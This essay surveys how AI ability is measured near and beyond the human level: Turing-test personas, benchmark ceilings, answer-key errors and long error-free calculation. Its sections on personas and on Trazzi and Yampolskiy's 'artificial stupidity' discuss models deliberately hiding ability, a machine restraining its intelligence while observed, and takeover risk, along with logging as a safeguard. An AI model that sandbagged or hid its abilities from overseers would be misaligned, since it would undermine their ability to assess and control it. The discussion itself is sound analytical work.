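Kabbach also expected language models to do badly, but he based his argument on what Turing's test requires. He distinguishes intelligence, the ordinary behaviour of ordinary people, from smartness, an ideal of correct and exceptional behaviour. For example, people who write English are supposed to spell every word correctly, but hardly anyone always does, so a program with perfect spelling models the ideal rather than the people. He asks "who needs machines that make mistakes?" and thinks systems like ChatGPT are unlikely to pass because users want them to be correct.

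He grants that developers could train the same models to make mistakes, but the mistakes would have to be ones that normal people make. He regards identifying those mistakes and assembling the data to teach them as a serious scientific problem.

GPT-4.5's results with the basic prompt fit this account fairly well. The prompt told it to seem human, but it still lost nearly two-thirds of its games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take. The persona prompt made up the difference without new training or a collection of human errors. Kabbach's problem remains for anyone who wants a machine that makes the same kinds of mistakes as real people, and as often. GPT-4.5 could pass without a solution to that problem because a judge cannot estimate anyone's error rate from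 a few messages about college and work.

Bergen attributes much of the models' success to making mistakes as a human would, rather than to displaying knowledge. The judges' comments about typos and errors partly support this. But the persona prompt changed the models' language and character at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much the mistakes contributed.

A normal witness should win about half its games against other normal witnesses. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, so a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The judges evidently detected a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, but they mistook the machine for the person. Jones and Bergen reply that some people would also beat other people at this game because of their personality or way of writing. In their view, the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a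 human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI. Kabbach makes the related point that the human witnesses try to act as they think a normal person should. The game then measures how well witnesses fit an ideal of normal behaviour, which a well-instructed machine may do better than most people.

Seeming human is the one ability that an imitation test can measure above the human level. Human witnesses average 50% when they compete with one another, so a machine can score well above them. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, but that may not be superhuman, because only the machine had instructions to play a character. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well if told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

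### What the persona held back

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing how the model behaved, while its knowledge and skill at arithmetic stayed the same. The win rate therefore did not measure ability. ELIZA's win rate was also similar to GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o is far more able. A model that passes by adopting a persona could have almost any level of hidden ability, as expected from the argument about deliberate error.

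The models may sometimes have used Turing's trick of answering wrongly on purpose, and Jones and Bergen remark that a model apparently has to pretend not to know about subjects that most people know little about. But judges seldom tested knowledge or reasoning, so in most conversations a model had no difficult answer to withhold and could chat about its day without revealing how much it knew.

Jones and Bergen told the models to pass for human even in the basic prompt, so the experiment has no condition in which the models answered as well as they could. A researcher could still estimate what the persona hid, because Jones and Bergen have published the transcripts and Meta has released the LLaMa model. The researcher could collect the factual questions and sums that judges put to LLaMa, ask it the same questions without a persona, and mark both sets of answers. The difference would show how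 much ability the persona hid on those questions, but finding out how far the ability extends would require harder ones.

### Limiting a machine on purpose

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose limiting a machine's abilities rather than hiding them behind a persona. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately restrict it to match a person's ability. Games programmers do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot, so that the player learns where the attack is coming from without getting hurt. When Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that makes appointments by telephone, it similarly had the system say "uh" like a hesitant caller.

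Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to use the same idea for safety. They worry that an artificial general intelligence without such limits could greatly exceed people in nearly every field, and that people could then lose control of it. A machine that remembers, calculates and plans no better than a person should be easier to manage.

Their most specific limit is on storage. They take up Turing's suggestion that ten million bits, a little over a megabyte, might be a practicable capacity for playing the imitation game. They think more than about ten gigabytes would be unsafe, because the machine could then store a copy of Wikipedia. They would also limit its short-term memory to two or three items, slow its image processing, make it take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes, and forbid it to rewrite its own code.

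These limits would exclude the models that have passed as human. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about eighty times the storage limit. Smaller models exist, and a better design might need far less storage. But Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a machine under such heavy constraints may be incapable of general intelligence.

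They also recommend giving the machine human biases, which is the least convincing part of the proposal. They expect the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long things will take, to stop a machine from successfully planning a takeover. But a machine with that bias might attempt a takeover that a better planner would have recognised as hopeless. They hope confirmation bias would strengthen the machine's belief that it is useful to help people, but it would strengthen the opposite belief if the machine started with that one. They do warn that biases can lead to irrational behaviour and should be introduced with caution.

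Restricting the hardware is not enough either, because a machine that runs no faster than a brain may still reason better. Nothing guarantees that evolution found the most efficient way to think. The designers would therefore have to specify human limits for each task. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that this is at least as hard as passing the Turing test, since it requires knowing which questions a person could answer in a given time and what answers people would be likely to give. They add that a ban on self-improvement may be very hard to enforce and may conflict with keeping the machine open to correction.

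Even if designers did all this, they would need a way to check that the machine was really limited and not just acting that way. Trazzi and Yampolskiy discuss the possibility that a machine could realise people were observing it and restrain its intelligence until it no longer felt threatened. They suggest recording which processes run, when, and how much computing power each task takes, in logs that the machine cannot erase. For ordinary software, such a record could expose a program that calculates a product exactly and then changes a digit. For a language model, the log might not label any step as multiplication, so someone would first have to work out what the model was computing.

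## The ceiling in scored tests

A machine has no reason to pretend in a scored test, but its score can still fail to show how able it is. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, warns that two test-takers who both score 99% may not have the same capabilities, because the test may not separate high performers well.

Burden distinguishes performance on a test from the capability behind it. For a maze-solving system, performance might be the percentage of mazes it solves, and capability might be the size of the largest maze it can solve reliably. The percentage depends on which mazes the examiner chose and cannot exceed 100, while the size can keep growing.

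### Where IQ scores run out

The IQ formula has no maximum, but the number of people in the world limits how high a score anyone can have. Among 8.2 billion people, the most extreme rank is 1 in 8.2 billion. On a bell curve, that rarity falls about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of about 195 at 15 points per standard deviation. *Visualising brightness*, which preserves a rarity chart by Rodrigo de la Jara, gives the same limit for the same reason.

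Doubling the world's population would raise the IQ limit by less than two points, and a hundred billion people would raise it only to about 201. An IQ of 250 can still be calculated, as ten standard deviations above the mean, but it corresponds to about 1 person in 10²³, and no population is that large.

Published tests stop much earlier. RIOT IQ's *What does an IQ of 165 mean*, a page from a company that sells IQ tests, reports that the publisher's documentation for the WAIS-5, the current Wechsler test for adults, gives a range of 40 to 160. An IQ of 160 is a rarity of about 1 in 32,000, and test publishers do not examine nearly enough people to find many who are that rare. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Extended Norms*, report that among the 2,200 children whose results set the scale for the WISC-V, the Wechsler test for children, only 16 had any composite score of 150 or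 more. (A composite combines several subtests, and each child has several composites. For any single one, the bell curve predicts about one such child in the whole sample.)

Psychologists who work with gifted children had already run into this ceiling, and Raiford and colleagues describe extended norms that raise it. The ordinary norms give at most 19 points on each subtest, while the extended norms go up to 28, and to 210 for composite scores. When psychologists applied both sets of norms to 108 highly gifted children, 43% got a higher full-scale IQ from the extended norms. The average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3, but the effect was much larger at the top, where the highest verbal comprehension score rose from 155 to 180.

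The extended norms also have limits. On the bell curve, only about one child in nine trillion would score 210. Nine trillion is over a thousand times the number of people alive, so the highest scores come from extending a formula rather than comparing children. The subtests still have ceilings. On Digit Span, in which the child repeats strings of digits, a child who has just turned six earns 28 points for any raw score from 39 to 54.

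Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten language models most of an earlier adult version, the WAIS-IV. Most of the models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile for working memory, which includes Digit Span. The longest adult strings have eight or nine digits, so a program that could repeat a million digits would get the same score as a person who could repeat nine. The percentile may also overstate the models' memory, because they received the digits as text and could refer back to them while answering, whereas a person hears them once.

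The researchers left out the processing speed subtests because they could not give them to a model in a way that allowed a fair comparison with people. The profile therefore omits speed, which might have been the models' most obviously superhuman result. The scale worked well at the low end, where it detected a serious weakness in the models of 2024. Those that could process images scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles for visual reasoning.

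### Questions that are too easy

Item response theory explains in more detail why a test measures poorly near its ceiling. It places the test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version of this model with added terms for lucky guesses, careless slips by able test-takers, and how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

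In the Rasch model, the information that one answer provides about ability is P(1 − P). This is largest, at 0.25, when the test-taker has an even chance, because then the examiner has no idea what will happen. If the examiner is already 99.99% sure of a right answer, getting one provides almost no information. Information adds up over the questions, and the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated ability, is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a test of 100 equally difficult questions, this gives:

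| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Total information | Standard error | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 0.2 | practically none |
| 2 | 88% | 10.5 | 0.3 | 3 in a million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.66 | 1.2 | 51% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 15 | 99.5% |

Of the last two test-takers, one makes a mistake about once in 150 questions and the other about once in 22,000. But the weaker one gets full marks on this test about half the time, and usually loses only one mark otherwise.

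Adding more questions of the same difficulty is a very inefficient remedy. To measure the strongest test-taker with a standard error of 0.2, the examiner would need about 550,000 of them, compared with 100 questions that the test-taker had an even chance of answering correctly.

A further problem is that full marks give no finite estimate of ability. The usual method is to choose the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. On this test, that ability exceeds the difficulty of the questions by the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. This is 3.9 units for 98 right answers and 4.6 for 99, but 100 right answers would require dividing by zero. The probability of full marks is 51% for a test-taker 5 units above the difficulty, 78% at 6 and 91% at 7, and it keeps rising towards 100%, so a higher ability always fits a perfect score slightly better.

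Full marks still give the examiner a lower limit on ability. A test-taker less than about 3.5 units above the difficulty would get full marks less than 5% of the time, so the true ability is probably higher than that, but the test sets no upper limit. The standard error of 15 is not a usable margin, because a test-taker that strong nearly always gets full marks, which leaves no estimate to put a margin around.

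An analyst can get a finite estimate of ability by assuming beforehand that abilities follow a bell curve, but the estimate then depends largely on that assumption. A curve that describes human abilities pulls a machine's estimate towards the human range.

Land and Bikel analysed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 test questions. Before fitting their curves, they removed 1,685 questions (8%) that could not help to rank the models because every text-generating model had given the same answer, usually the right one.

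### Mistakes in the answer key

In the Rasch model, a sufficiently able test-taker always matches the answer key. But if the key is wrong, a more able test-taker is less likely to match it. Land and Bikel used this reversal to look for mistakes in keys. They fitted two curves to each question, one in which an arbitrarily strong model always matches the key and one in which it never does, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. The key was wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged questions and 3% of the others. One key marked as correct a guide to Japanese business etiquette that said women are expected to lead meetings.

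These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which classified answer keys as wrong after combining the outputs of several strong models. If the strong models all made the same error, the method would flag a correct key, and GPT-5.4 might well confirm the flag. The method is a good way to find questions that a person should recheck.

Errors in an answer key can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question test has 30 errors. A system that answers every question correctly scores 970. Another system answers 980 correctly, but its 20 mistakes match errors in the key, perhaps because they are common human misconceptions or because it saw the test in training. It scores 990 and appears to be the better system. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes this danger for tests in which a system must identify a word's meaning in a sentence. The leading systems are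 within a point of one another and a few percent of the labels are wrong, so the wrong labels can decide the order.

When people label the data, it is unclear what a score above the human level means. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) raises this question about image recognition. The average person scores below 100% because they sometimes disagree with the people who wrote the labels. A machine that scores higher may recognise images better than the average person, or it may only agree more often with those labellers.

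Recent audits have found many errors in test answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a test for AI made up of very hard questions written by experts in many subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, in which 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84% and would seem to have room for improvement. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on its revised version of the exam.

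FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which teams of people competed with o4-mini-medium, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says the update released that June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The competition took place before the update, so faulty problems may have affected both sides' scores.

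The largest score gains come from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six benchmarks in which physicists judged whether AI models' apparent mistakes were due to the model, the question and its answer key, or the grading. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, it rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after the physicists repaired 29 problems and removed one.

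On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model for only 4 of the 152 apparent mistakes they examined. They checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty keys are concentrated among such questions if the model is good, so the result does not give the error rate for all the keys. The researchers also removed flawed questions, so the scores before and after come from different sets. For Humanity's Last Exam, the set shrank from 202 questions to 116.

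Many of the errors came from the grading software rather than the answer keys. In one problem about a rope tied around three balls, the key gave the tension as √6P/18 and the model gave P/(3√6). These are equal, but the program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no credit. Mistakes of this kind were the main problem on two of the three public-source benchmarks. Better software can fix them, and they are unrelated to the limits of human knowledge, but they affect the score in the same way as an error in the key, because a correct answer is marked wrong.

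Image benchmarks and school exams can also have errors in their answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of hard-to-classify pictures. For the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of the original errors were on pictures that probably had the wrong label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the questions on a high-school statistics exam that at most one of the models had got right, and found that the answer key was wrong for two of the exam's 25 multiple-choice questions.

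In most of these audits, people reexamined a question because a machine's answer differed from the key, and they could then see which answer was right. This works only while people can still check the machine's answer, which is often easier than producing it.

### Four situations beyond the human level

Correcting the key raises the ceiling to 100% but does not remove it. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes four situations that can arise when machines reach the human level on a task:

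- **Ceiling.** The score cannot go beyond the human level, because people supply the right answers or because the task is to resemble people. The Turing test is his clearest example. A program that imitates human voices is another, since a voice cannot do better than sound completely human.
- **Projectional.** The score continues past the human level, but its size has no clear meaning. Video game scores are of this kind.
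- **Transitional.** The examiner can make harder versions of the task once machines have mastered the first ones, for example by adding blur or noise to photographs.
- **Universal.** The designers define the task and its difficulty without reference to human performance from the beginning. In predicting brain cancer, for example, the right answer depends on whether the patient develops cancer within, say, five years, whatever the doctors expected.

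Hernández-Orallo's example of a projectional score is Pac-Man. A program called the Hybrid Reward Architecture reached the maximum score of 999,990 points. He gives 15,693 points as the average human score and 266,330 as the best. Dividing the program's score by the best human score gives a ratio of about 4, which he calls meaningless because a game's designers choose its points arbitrarily.

The ratio between the two scores depends on how the game awards points. If every player received 250,000 points for starting, the program would have 1,249,990 points and the person 516,330, and the ratio would fall from about 3.8 to 2.4 although both had played as before. The ratio also depends on the choice of person, and is about 64 when the program is compared with the average human score. The program's higher score shows that it played better by the rules of the game, but not how much better. Since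 999,990 is the maximum, an even better program could not have scored more.

Ratios are more informative when the unit has a meaning outside the test. For example, if a machine can multiply numbers with four times as many digits as a person can handle, multiplying them by the school method takes sixteen times as many single-digit multiplications. A multiplication test is transitional if the examiner starts with five-digit numbers and lengthens them when machines stop making mistakes, and universal if the number of digits defines the difficulty from the start, as on a scale built to avoid the ceiling.

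The transitional approach can also work for some tasks that depend on human labels. An examiner can label a sharp photograph and then blur it until no person could recognise what it shows. If a machine still gives the right label, it has beaten people at recognising blurred pictures, even though a person supplied the answer. But blurring does not correct a mistaken label, and enough of it removes the information that any system would need.

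Even a universal task can have a ceiling on its score. If a system correctly predicted every case of cancer in the sample, it would get 100%, and so would any better system. Hernández-Orallo therefore wants designers to identify what makes some cases harder than others, and to include cases too hard for people to solve.

### How quickly benchmarks run out

AI researchers have mostly dealt with the ceiling by replacing the test. Hernández-Orallo calls this cycle "challenge-solve-and-replace". SQuAD 1.1, a reading comprehension test, gave way to SQuAD 2.0, and the language benchmark GLUE gave way to SuperGLUE. If the designers of the new, harder test again use human performance as the reference point and score by percentage, AI systems will reach its ceiling too.

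The cycle has continued with much harder questions. Romero and colleagues reported in 2026 that subject experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the best models score 85% to 88%. Ansari and colleagues concluded from their corrected scores that leading models have little room left to improve on the six physics benchmarks, including some that had seemed to show models were weak at physics.

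A benchmark can still distinguish between models that outscore humans. On GPQA Diamond, for example, two models could both beat the experts and still differ by several points. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) therefore define saturation without human baselines, which they also note are often unavailable or inconsistent. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty.

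By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% even among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the link with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as expected, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

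The count of 29 depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 2,500 questions. The ordinary standard error of the gap is 0.8 percentage points, which gives an index of 0.002, or very low saturation. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 50, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not distort the comparison. This raises the standard error to 5.7 points and the index to 0.88, which counts as high saturation. When they tried the actual number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. So their ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than their finding that about half are saturated.

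Scores can also stop rising because of faults in the test. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, sometimes rejects code that works. A plateau on such a benchmark could mean that the models have stopped improving, or that they already solve nearly every task that the test can mark as solved.

### How good the human baselines are

Each replacement also needs a new human baseline, because the old one applies only to the old questions. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed how AI researchers collect these baselines. According to Romero and colleagues, the review found samples that were small or drawn from whoever was available, comparisons between people and models that had answered different sets of questions, and results without any measure of uncertainty.

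A small sample can easily make the human average look too high or too low. If ten people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 59% to 81%. Journalists could report that a model scoring 78% has passed the human level, but another ten people from the same population might well average 80%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled. If all ten are graduate students, the average for adults in general could be well outside it.

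Scores from different question sets can be impossible to compare. If people answer 50 questions from a benchmark and average 80%, and a model answers all 500 and scores 75%, the people may be better or their questions may have been easier. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* also lists faults in how people created the test data among its reasons for doubting claims of superhuman language understanding. Wrong answer keys lower the human baseline as well as the model's score, so an expert average of 70% may understate how much the experts know.

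## Long calculation without error

Human limits are better documented for calculation than for most abilities, because people have competed at it and kept records. At the first Mental Calculation World Cup, held in Germany in 2004, 17 competitors had fifteen minutes to multiply ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in their heads. Alberto Coto of Spain won with eight correct answers. Aaryan Shukla of India, who won the 2022 cup at the age of twelve, set a new event record for multiplication, so Coto's result is not the human limit. For simple sums, the fastest people do about five additions a second. Jorge Mendoza Huertas of Peru added a hundred single-digit numbers in 18.23 seconds in 2014.

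These results give a rough idea of how often trained people slip. The school method needs 64 single-digit multiplications to multiply two eight-digit numbers. If Coto attempted all ten problems and got two wrong, he made about one slip that spoiled an answer for every 300 multiplications. He may have run out of time instead, and mental calculators have their own shortcuts, so the true figure could be several times better or worse. In 2012 Amit Garg divided ten-digit numbers by five-digit numbers ten times in under six minutes without error, but an attempt with errors might never have entered the record books.

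Some record calculations are shorter than they sound. Alexis Lemaire found the 13th root of a 100-digit number in 3.625 seconds, including the time to read the number. Such a root has only eight digits, and the first is always a 4.

People have gone much further on paper. William Shanks, an English amateur mathematician, published pi to 707 decimal places in 1873, but only the first 527 were right. D. F. Ferguson found the error in 1944 with a mechanical desk calculator. Shanks already had the 527 correct places by 1853, so the ones he added afterwards were of no use. William Rutherford calculated 208 digits in 1841 and got 152 right.

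Shanks's calculation of pi to 707 places is still the record for a calculation by hand. He used a formula that adds up two long series of fractions. Reaching 707 places takes about 650 terms, and nearly all of them need two long divisions that run to hundreds of digits. The divisions alone take nearly half a million steps, and Shanks made at least one mistake that he didn't catch.

### What length does to an error rate

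If each step of a calculation is right with probability p, whatever happened in the earlier steps, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the formula's assumptions, which are that steps fail independently and that the answer is right if and only if every step is. It also gives an upper bound. If ε is the error rate per step, the chance of success is at most e^(−εn), so success is unlikely once n is much larger than 1/ε.

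| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 99.0% | 37% | 0.005% | practically none |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999999% | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.9% |

A test of ten-step problems barely separates the calculator in the first row from the one in the last. On a hundred such problems, the first calculator, which makes an error once in a thousand steps, would still get full marks 37% of the time, and the last would do so practically every time. A single 10,000-step problem would almost certainly tell them apart.

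The formula also gives the length at which a calculator starts to fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the number of steps a system can complete with success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy on each step. For a 50% chance of success, a step accuracy of 99% allows 69 steps, 99.9% allows 693 and 99.99% allows 6,931. On a test of single steps, these improvements would raise the score by 0.9 and then 0.09 points, so the system would seem to have nearly stopped improving.

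### Checking, and errors that are not independent

Checking helps long calculations far more than short ones. If a calculator that makes an error once in a thousand steps corrects 99 of every 100 errors, its chance of finishing ten steps correctly rises from 99% to 99.99%. Its chance of finishing 10,000 steps correctly rises from 0.005% to about 90%.

Casting out nines is an old check that compares remainders after division by nine, which people can find by adding up the digits. It would have exposed the wrong sum in Turing's 1950 paper. But it misses any slip that changes the answer by a multiple of nine, such as swapping two neighbouring digits. Redoing the whole calculation catches those slips unless the person repeats the mistake, as someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 would.

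If errors come in clusters, a long calculation can succeed much more often than the formula predicts. A clerk who makes no errors on nine days out of ten, but makes one in every hundred steps on the tenth, averages one error in a thousand steps. That clerk would complete a 1,000-step calculation correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a clerk whose errors are spread evenly.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that language models also have unevenly spread errors. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words or numbers. If every token had a 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token answers would be correct, yet models write coherent pages. According to the paper, this is possible because most of the risk lies in a few key tokens and models often correct themselves partway. This is less reassuring for calculation than for prose, because a single wrong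 digit makes a product wrong.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models doing repetitive tasks were almost perfect up to a certain length, and then their accuracy fell to zero faster than it would if errors were independent. So a model's accuracy over n steps can be higher or lower than pⁿ, and nobody can safely predict its accuracy over 10,000 steps from its accuracy over ten.

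### Exact programs and language models

A conventional program for multiplying large numbers splits each number into blocks of digits, then multiplies the blocks and adds the carries by fixed rules. It can multiply two thousand-digit numbers, which would take a million single-digit multiplications by hand, in a small fraction of a second. The procedure itself involves no chance, although programmers make mistakes, some number formats round off or overflow, and hardware can fail. Daniel Shanks and John Wrench used a computer to calculate pi to 100,000 places, far beyond what anyone had done by hand.

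Language models run on similar hardware but do not calculate this way. A model receives an arithmetic problem as text and predicts the next tokens. Nothing automatically sends the numbers to the circuits that could multiply them exactly. The model has to produce the digits from patterns learned in training, or write out the working and get each line right.

Early models were bad at long calculations. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%, and that accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems. They then trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included every step of the working. One training run continued for 420,000 steps and cost $50,000,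 but performance on larger problems did not improve.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of a problem to similar pieces from training, instead of learning a method that works at any length. They found that models learned shortcuts for the beginning and end of an answer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models struggle with the middle digits, which depend on many partial products and carries. It also cites a study in which models could find the first digit but often not the last, even though the last digit has the easiest shortcut.

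Newer models can multiply longer numbers, but they still have a limit. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any working, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones unless they write it out. *Beyond Accuracy* found that leading models got more than half of multiplications right up to eight digits, and that every model failed at fifteen. Champion mental calculators have roughly the same range. A patient person with a pencil could do better, since multiplying two fifteen-digit numbers takes only 225 single-digit multiplications and some addition.

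*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that models' accuracy depends strongly on the total number of digits multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. By this measure, 40,002 × 30,001 has a load of 40, while 47,382 × 39,561, with the same number of digits, has a load of 100. A person working on paper would also find the first product easier, because most of its partial products are zero.

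*Close enough?* (2026) tests models on 16,991 problems, including every product of two two-digit numbers, and counts an answer as right only if every digit is correct. Its largest problems multiply a three-digit number by a four-digit one. This limit is reasonable for studying the kinds of error that models make, but it means the test cannot measure how well they do longer multiplications.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

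In 2025, researchers argued about whether failures over many steps show that models cannot reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31, ten take 1,023 and twenty take over a million.

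"The Illusion of Thinking" asked models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to list every move in a Tower of Hanoi solution without tools, and used a simulator to check the lists. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and they solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

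*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the test. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to twelve disks but not thirteen. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. He also noticed that the larger versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, so models had lost marks for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism.

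Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. His explanation of the other Hanoi failures is weaker. He concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues report in the revised version that with ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first hundred or so, about a tenth of the way through. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

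The failures do not fit a constant error rate either. If Claude made one mistake per hundred moves, it would solve the puzzle with five disks only 73% of the time, but it did much better. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th move with twelve, although the procedure is the same.

Both sides claimed more than their evidence supported. The models knew the method, or at least could reproduce a well-known program for it, but they could not carry it out by hand for a few hundred moves, and that failure is what matters for a test of long calculation.

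### Running sums and a million moves

To measure execution on its own, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then received a list of words and had to look up their numbers and keep a running total.

When models received one word at a time and had to answer immediately, all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was still correct after 15 turns less than half the time. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model saw, the more often it got the next step wrong. Larger models did better with long records but were still affected by past mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 that wrote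 out their reasoning were not affected, possibly because they worked on each new turn without referring to their old answers.

The researchers also gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. The difference is less than 0.2 percentage points per step, which a short test would probably miss. GPT-5's error rate also looks better than Coto's in 2004, but Coto was multiplying in his head, while GPT-5 was adding and could write out its working.

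Two months later, a much weaker model took part in a much longer calculation. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and had no calculation tools. Each call to the model covered one move. The model received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new positions. An ordinary program then passed these positions to the next call.

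MAKER asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. With p at 99.9%, a lead of one vote leaves an error rate of one in a thousand, and the chance of completing the puzzle is effectively zero. A lead of two reduces the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 35% chance of success. A lead of three reduces it to one in a billion, and the chance becomes 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

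Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped very little, but they applied it to final answers. After thousands of steps, a correct final answer may be too rare to win a vote, whereas voting on each move stops a mistake before later moves depend on it.

Voting also requires the model's mistakes to be reasonably independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 moves twice, the model got no move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model was more likely to make mistakes when its reply was very long or in the wrong format, so MAKER discarded such replies.

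Even so, one hard enough step could make the method fail. If the model is right only 40% of the time at some step and its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins just 23% of the time when a vote is decided by a lead of three, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further. *LEAD* (2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle with the strategy supplied, and found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. MAKER had the advantage of a task with very uniform steps, and people had worked out both the strategy and how to divide up the task.

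### Results from 2026

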